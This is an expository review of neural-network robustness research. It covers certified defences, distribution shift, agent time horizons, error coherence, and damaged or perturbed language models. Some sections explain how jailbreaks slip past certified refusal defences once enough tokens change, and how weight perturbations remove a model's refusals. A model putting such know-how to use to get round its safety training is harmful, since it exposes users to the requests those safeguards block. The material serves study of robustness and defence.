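*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to certify a network without knowing anything about its steepness. The method makes many copies of an image and changes every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. The guarantee applies only to this vote, and the underlying network may be as steep as before.

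Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote can't change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error. It was only an estimate because it assumed a flat boundary, which real networks don't have. The calculation is a proof when applied to the vote because, of all the networks that win 99 per cent of the votes at an image, one with a flat boundary loses them fastest as the image moves. The noise makes even that network's decline gradual, with its share falling to 88 per cent at half the certified radius and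 50 per cent at the full radius of 1.16.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. They used a cautious lower estimate, chosen so that the chance of issuing a false certificate for an image was at most 0.1 per cent. If 99,000 copies agree, this caution reduces the radius only from 1.16 to about 1.15. If 99 out of just 100 copies agree, the radius at the same confidence is only 0.67. When the vote is too close, the method returns no answer.

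Graphs of certified accuracy against radius also show an abrupt drop caused by the number of copies, not by the network. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate of pA stays just below 1, so no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ. The curve declines gradually up to that radius and then falls to zero.

More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides details that the network needs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results for the best noise level at each radius:

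| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware used. Later researchers raised accuracy by cleaning up each noisy copy before the network labeled it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as the best tool for this.

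*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the sampled votes with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports 81 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29 per cent for an earlier method at the same radius, where distance is the sum of all the pixel changes. But trained networks are nonlinear near their inputs, so the reliability of these certificates depends on how good the approximation is.

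### Networks with a built-in limit

A network can also be designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which makes the guarantee certain instead of 99.9 per cent likely. Designers usually build the layers from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. These layers cannot stretch distances, so the product of their constants is at most 1, however many layers there are. One pass through the network then gives both the label and its certified radius.

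In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to 2 billion weights. They kept each layer's weights as a rotation or reflection throughout training, and used shifts to move information across the image. The table gives their best results by certified radius. For the two CIFAR tests, they added artificially generated images to the training set.

| Test | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
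|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These radii are small. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. Shifting every value by 8 levels, the leaderboard's limit, moves the image by about 1.7, four times the largest radius in the table.

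On full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certified 41.2 per cent of photographs at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37 per cent at a radius of 1 in 2019, by voting. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical. A user who can accept that chance, and thousands of passes through the network per image, can still certify more photographs at a radius of 1 by voting.

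An exact verifier gives the most complete answer because it either proves that no change to the input within a stated distance alters the label or finds one that does. This problem is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, so exact verification is impractical for large ones. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

Most of these proofs assume the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found inputs that, because of rounding, violated certificates issued by a formally verified program. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's solution calculates how far rounding could move the scores and allows for it.

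Programs that issue certificates can also underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the program uses 0.8 when the true constant is 1, it overstates every radius by 25 per cent.

### What smoothness costs

Smooth networks may also need to be much larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p adjustable weights that learns from n examples, each a list of d numbers. They proved that if the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

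√(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes only about n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The theorem requires that the model's output change smoothly with its weights and that the weights not be extremely large. The labels must contain some real randomness, because otherwise a smooth function with few weights might fit them perfectly. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives almost the same output for nearly every random input. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

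The proof begins with a single function of Lipschitz constant L, chosen independently of the data, and labels that are randomly +1 or −1. Isoperimetry keeps the function's output close to its average, so it is very unlikely to reach both values where the labels require them. Leaving out constants, the chance that it fits all n labels is at most e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

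CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The law gives a constant of about 10 for a network with 1.5 million weights, and about 1 for one with 150 million. It applies to inputs scaled so that typical distances between them are around 1, so at a constant of 10 the output could change from −1 to +1 within a fifth of the typical distance.

These figures are only illustrative, because the law leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and real photographs may not meet its conditions. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. If the effective dimension were 30, nd would fall to 1.5 million. Bubeck and Sellke made a similar adjustment for ImageNet and estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, though they called this reasoning highly speculative. The largest network that Hu and colleagues trained is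 still well below that range.

The law also concerns only the worst case. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data with an extremely small average slope, as long as it is steep in a few places. Having enough weights makes smoothness possible but does not guarantee it. One way to avoid the law's limit on smoothness altogether is to stop training before the model starts to fit the noise.

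Mathematicians are still extending the result. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it from numerical predictions to classifiers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks.

Accuracy may fall abruptly as networks are trained against stronger attacks. *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* proposes that training against small attacks works about as well as ordinary training, but that performance worsens sharply once the attacks pass a certain strength. The evidence comes from linear models, where this threshold can be derived from theory, and from experiments with deep networks.

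### Certificates for language models

A certificate for text needs a different measure of distance, usually the number of characters or tokens that an attacker changes. Brau and colleagues bound how much each layer's output can change per edit. One pass through a text classifier then gives the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it can withstand.

For chatbots, researchers have mostly adapted voting. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. If each altered copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of defeating the attack, at least half of ten copies will defeat it 99.4 per cent of the time.

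The proof for SmoothLLM assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate declined exponentially instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore allows for a small chance that the jailbreak still succeeds, which it estimates from two known kinds of attack. A new kind of attack might not follow the same pattern.

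In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of a request by randomly deleting parts of the user's text while leaving the fixed instructions intact. Suppose a request has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20 of them. If an attacker replaces three tokens, about 51 per cent of copies contain none of the replacements. So if the model refused every copy of the original request, it will still refuse most copies of the altered one. With four replacements, only 40 per cent of copies are unaffected, so a majority of refusals is no longer guaranteed.

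Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to handle incomplete text. On Meta's language model Llama-3, their method reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent was measured in tests, and the proof covers only attacks that change no more than the certified number of elements.

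### What no certificate covers

The distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Deleting "not" from "do not send the file" takes one edit but reverses the instruction, so a model certified to respond identically to both sentences would be wrong about one of them. An attacker can also completely reword a harmful request or translate it, exceeding any practical limit on edits while keeping the meaning the same. With images, moving the camera slightly can change nearly every pixel value without changing the subject.

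The certificate guarantees nothing outside the certified radius, R. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because for any change even slightly larger than R, some network with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A particular network may keep its answer under larger changes, but the certificate provides no evidence that it does. High certified accuracy on one set of photographs also doesn't guarantee similar radii on photographs of another kind.

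Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, since checking whether it is correct would require knowing the true answer. If a network confidently labels a benign tumour as malignant, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every scan within the radius. A model's approval of a harmful plan could likewise be certified, and with a larger radius the model would be certain to approve more small revisions of the plan.

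## How performance falls on unfamiliar and harder inputs

Outside a certified radius, developers have to test a network to learn how it behaves. Researchers have mostly done this by making inputs less like the training data or tasks longer and harder. Average performance usually declines gradually in both cases, although the change on a single photograph or task can be abrupt.

### Damaged and unfamiliar photographs

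In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on ordinary damage instead of deliberate attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and digital noise, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. Average accuracy tends to fall gradually as severity rises, because some photographs can take much more damage than others before a classifier mislabels them.

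Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet classifiers were much more accurate than the older AlexNet but had gained almost nothing in relative robustness, which measures how much accuracy a network loses when images are damaged. For example, if damage lowers an old network's accuracy from 60 to 30 per cent and a newer one's from 75 to 45, the newer network is more accurate on damaged photographs but loses the same 30 points. They also found that one defence against adversarial examples gave substantial protection against common disturbances even though attackers had already learned to bypass it, so a method that fails in the worst case can still help in the average case.

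Damage to inputs is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks on familiar and shifted data, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Networks that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, and this nearly linear relation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

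The line appears when Φ⁻¹ converts each accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. Miller and colleagues offered a possible explanation in which the data themselves follow bell curves. A linear classifier's accuracy is then Φ(s), where s is the strength of its signal relative to the noise. If a shift multiplies s by the same factor r for every classifier, then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = r · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

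If r is 0.6, classifiers that score 90, 95 and 99 per cent on familiar data will score 78, 84 and 92 per cent on shifted data.

This makes performance under a known shift fairly predictable, but it doesn't show that a network fails gradually as shifts grow, because the line compares different networks under the same shift. The value of r may also differ widely between shifts. A network with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data would score 93 per cent under a shift where r is 0.9 and 57 per cent under one where r is 0.1. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system that keeps its abilities under a shift is pursuing the wrong goal.

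The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can also break down. A shift may add noise in only some directions, which does the most harm to classifiers that rely on those directions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between the two accuracies for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

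Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse, with networks that are more accurate on familiar data doing worse on shifted data. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the right answer. For example, a network may memorise mislabelled tissue images by the exact shade of their stain. This causes few errors at the hospital that supplied the images, where the shade hardly varies, but it may cause many at a hospital that uses a different stain.

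A developer who lacks the correct answers (labels) for new data can still look for signs that a network performs poorly on it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracy on new data follows a line against their accuracy on the original data, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the paper uses it to estimate accuracy on the new data. The method is less helpful if the networks all learned the same shortcut, because they may then agree on the same wrong answers.

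### Very strange inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that networks' answers often drift towards a constant when inputs are unlike anything in their training. Many researchers expect erratic and overconfident answers in these cases. The constant is often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the network's inner layers, so the fixed amounts that each layer adds to every input have more influence on the result.

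The constant that a network's outputs drift towards depends on the loss and the training data. For a network that predicts a number and is trained with squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a classifier with the usual loss, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a network that learned from equal numbers of ten kinds of animal would drift towards 10 per cent for each. Failing this way is safe if the system passes uncertain cases to a person.

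Drifting towards the typical training answer on unfamiliar inputs is unsafe when that answer is the dangerous one. If 99 per cent of the requests used to train a filter for harmful requests were harmless, a filter that drifted this way would assign a probability of about 99 per cent to a very strange request being harmless. A self-driving car that drifted towards its average steering angle would go roughly straight ahead, even on a bend.

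Designers can sometimes make the constant answer safer by letting the network abstain. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess averages −3.5 points, so the best constant answer is to abstain. But networks only tend to drift toward the constant answer, and someone who searches for exceptions can find them, as Salvatore and colleagues did when they altered static until it was confidently labeled "cat".

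### Tasks that take people longer

For AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, the best-known measure of difficulty is how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed skilled people on software and other technical tasks, and defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the human completion time of tasks on which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

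Kwa and colleagues worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff run an agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success declines. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, 50 per cent of tasks at the horizon and 20 per cent of tasks four times as long.

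The curve is smooth, but results on individual tasks are often all or nothing. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with the photographs in fog, the average declines gradually because different tasks become too hard at different lengths.

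Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

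By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

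METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times in the earlier data could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

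### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50 per cent horizon T is its half-life:

success rate = (1/2)^(t/T)

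Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

The formula also gives the task length for any required success rate p:

t = T · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If an agent completes half of tasks of length T, its predicted success rate is 80 per cent on tasks of length 0.32T, 99 per cent at about one seventieth of T, and 99.9 per cent at about one seven-hundredth. An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would therefore be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 59 minutes for 50 per cent success and 15 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to the predicted 0.32.

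If an agent fails at a constant rate, its chance of success falls with task length in the same way that the chance of getting every token right falls with the length of an answer. Ord took the fit of this model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4 per cent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

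In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which raises t/T to a power k:

success rate = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate, or hazard, is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the newest models, was similar. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

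The choice of curve matters little near the horizon but a great deal for high reliability. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the three formulas give:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Task length for 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

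The Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the 99 per cent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain". An agent's 50 per cent horizon therefore can't safely be used to calculate how long a task it can do while failing less than once in a hundred attempts.

A falling curve of this kind also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight. Average success is 71 per cent for one-hour tasks, 38 per cent for four-hour tasks and 25 per cent for eight-hour tasks. Each task has a constant failure rate, but the apparent rate falls from 29 per cent in the first hour to about 10 per cent an hour between the fourth and the eighth, because the agent's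 successes at longer lengths are mostly on the easier kind of task.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever β is 1 or less, a logistic horizon curve is compatible with constant hazards on every task and also with rising hazards. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases, but only if the start of a long task is as hard as a short task made up of the same steps.

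In four experiments, Zhao gave two open reasoning models a task whose individual steps a program could check, and compared their accuracy on the same first steps in a short version and in one with twice as many steps. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read. So a developer who tests an agent on only the first hour of a job may overestimate how well it will handle that hour when the job lasts all day.

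### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and automatically scorable, while real work is often neither. The November report added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

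Rating models on a graded scale showed more progress than asking only whether they were useful. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

Models' time horizons may be considerably shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolations would be about 9 hours and 6 hours. The exact ratios may be unreliable because the comparison uses extrapolated scores and different sets of tasks. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse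 on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a much sharper decline. They gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase while keeping the rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers compared reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with standard versions that don't.

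The standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which this happened, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more.

Part of this collapse could come from the scoring. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time at every tower size, with independent errors, it would solve 88 per cent of seven-disk towers, 36 per cent of ten-disk towers and 2 per cent of twelve-disk towers.

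*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, also objected that some answers were too long for the models to write out. At ten tokens per move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. When the author asked for a program that generates the moves instead, several models did well on towers they had been marked as failing. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, but the researchers still counted the models' attempts as failures.

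These objections seriously weaken the claim that the models had reached a basic limit on reasoning, but they don't explain every failure. One model solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed a solvable river puzzle that takes only 11. This failure supports the reply's other point, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, so testers can't assume a model will handle a short problem because it handled a longer one of another kind.

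The puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 are a poor guide to current ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of a set of tests, including puzzles, without writing out any reasoning. Its time horizon under that restriction was probably 15 to 40 minutes, while the same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to pass only 7 minutes by 2028. These results don't show whether Astra would still collapse on a large enough version of Apple's puzzles.

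### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A success rate also doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic's research programme, separates the two possibilities with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the study, error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

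Suppose the right answer to a question is A and two models each choose it 40 per cent of the time. The first chooses B whenever it is wrong, while the second divides its errors equally among B, C and D. Both have a total squared error of 1.2. Incoherence is the share of that error due to variance. For the first model, bias contributes 0.72 and variance 0.48, so incoherence is 40 per cent. For the second, bias contributes 0.48 and variance 0.72, so incoherence is 60 per cent.

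The study found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors than smaller models on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often at least as incoherent. In an artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so variance came to account for most of the error.

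*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures of capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable reading of its results on incoherence, the share of error due to variance, but incoherence can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² drops from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the model has become safer in both respects. A model could also pursue one bad goal by different means on each attempt, and a measure that compares only its actions would count much of that difference as variance.

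If a model fails a task in the same way every time, testers can find the problem with one run, but only if they thought to include that task. If it fails at random on a small share of runs, they have to repeat the task many times to expect to see a failure.

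## What happens when the weights are damaged or altered

The tests in the last section changed a network's inputs or tasks but not the network itself. Graceful degradation, as Rumelhart and McClelland originally meant it, concerns damage to the network. Researchers have since damaged language models with billions of weights, and the results depend heavily on which weights they change and in what direction.

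### Artificial strokes

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged language model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Their database covers 410 patients, but gaps in the records left 214 for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test. The model was LLaVA, which takes both pictures and text and has 13 billion weights. The researchers damaged one layer at a time by multiplying the weights of a random share of its units by random factors.

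The errors increased gradually. With 10 to 20 per cent of a layer altered and little noise, the model still named nearly every picture correctly. At 30 to 50 per cent it more often gave a wrong word, and at 60 to 90 per cent it increasingly gave no usable answer. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used the same model and report that the mildest damage lowered its naming accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while after the worst damage it named 10 to 25 per cent of pictures. The noise they added often changed a weight by as much as the weight's own size.

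The comparison with patients is harder to interpret. Fridriksson and colleagues worked out formulas that predict, from a patient's errors, how badly the stroke damaged each of 24 brain regions. They applied the formulas to the model's errors to get a hypothetical brain injury, then compared it with the real injuries of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The correlation with these patients' injuries was higher than the average for random groups of five patients in 67.1 per cent of conditions for naming and 68.3 per cent for sentences, where chance would give about 50 per cent. But the average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. Patients with similar errors tend to have similar injuries, so any set of errors resembling some patients' would probably beat chance, whatever produced it.

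The follow-up study offers better evidence because it tested whether the same pictures were hard for the model and for 88 patients. For six of eight kinds of response, pictures that often drew that response from patients tended to draw it from the model too (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). The other two kinds, which involve the sounds of words, such as saying "mat" for "cat", showed no significant correlation. The researchers had predicted this because the model doesn't process sounds.

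Other ways of damaging a model produce less human-like results, so a network that degrades gradually does not necessarily break down the way a brain does. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models of about a billion weights each. The damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43 per cent of responses, compared with 11 per cent in the human sample, and almost never showed the word-finding difficulty typical of aphasia.

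### Removing layers and single weights

Larger models can withstand more damage. When Roll and colleagues removed one component from a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights, they detected no symptoms. Symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once. Deleting a quarter of the weights in one type of component across those layers made the model repeat itself in 41 per cent of responses.

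In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of layers from language models. They removed the block whose output differed least from its input, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. Models from Meta's Llama-2 family kept most of their score on multiple-choice exams until roughly half the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The retrained models' loss on ordinary text rose steadily throughout, with no jump where the exam scores collapsed.

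Fridriksson and colleagues take this contrast as a reason to doubt the tests. If a model can lose 40 per cent of its layers and still pass a test of language understanding, either those layers contributed nothing to understanding or the test doesn't measure it. A simpler possibility is that the undamaged model scored the right option well above the others, and the damage reduced that margin before it changed any answers.

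Mengxia Yu and colleagues showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting a single weight can ruin a model. Without it, a Llama model with 7 billion weights could no longer write meaningful text, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to about the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

Both results follow from how a transformer passes information along. Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Most deep layers change the total only slightly, so when one is missing, the next layer still receives nearly the input it was trained on. The super weight usually sits in an early layer, where it helps produce one enormous number that stays in the running total, and the later layers were all trained with that number present. Yu and colleagues found that without the super weight, models gave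 much more probability to filler words such as "the".

A model can have plenty of spare layers and still depend on one weight that all of them rely on. Random damage will rarely reveal this, because deleting 1,000 weights at random from a model with 7 billion has a one in 7 million chance of hitting a particular one. McClelland's square-root rule for lost connections doesn't predict the effect of losing such a weight, because it describes memories in which no single connection matters much.

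### The safety basin

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also keep refusing them after considerable random damage, but only up to a point. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They moved each model's weights θ along a random direction d:

new weights = θ + α · d

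They rescaled d so that its norm in each layer matched the norm of that layer's weights. An α of 0.1 therefore changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. At each of 20 steps along d, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

When the weights were changed slightly, the models refused harmful requests about as reliably as before. With larger changes, refusals disappeared so suddenly that Peng and colleagues compared the drop to a step function, although the models could still write fluently. The researchers called the safe region around the original weights a safety basin, and it was wider in larger models.

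Their VISAGE score summarises the basin in one number, the average safety margin over values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, usually along three random directions. The safety margin at each sampled point is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. If no requests succeed at half the points and 60 per cent succeed at the other half, the margins are 100 and 40, and the score is 70.

The formula leaves out points where every request succeeds, so taken literally it measures the basin's depth more than its width. A model that refuses every request until α reaches 0.1 and none beyond that would score 100, and so would a model that switches at 0.4.

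It is hard to tell from an ordinary safety test how much change a model can withstand. The four unaltered models failed to refuse between 0.19 and 2.5 per cent of 520 harmful requests, but their basins differed in both depth and width. Peng and colleagues found that models with higher VISAGE scores tended to be safer after fine-tuning.

Peng and colleagues also reported that general abilities declined gradually, while safety dropped abruptly. Some of this contrast may come from the scoring. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that Peng and colleagues measured abilities by the probabilities a model gave to answers, but judged each refusal as a success or a failure. When Chen and colleagues scored abilities as right or wrong, they found basins there too, with performance nearly stable under small changes to the weights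 and then collapsing under larger ones. With random noise added to every weight of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a coding test fell from 0.88 to 0.86 at a noise level of 0.002, to 0.74 at 0.004 and to zero at 0.006. When they scored performance by probability, it changed smoothly.

Chen and colleagues don't think the basins are only a product of right-or-wrong scoring. Inside a basin, the altered model often worded its answer quite differently and still got it right, so the stability didn't come only from the most probable words keeping their order. Larger models also had wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, hardly had one, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

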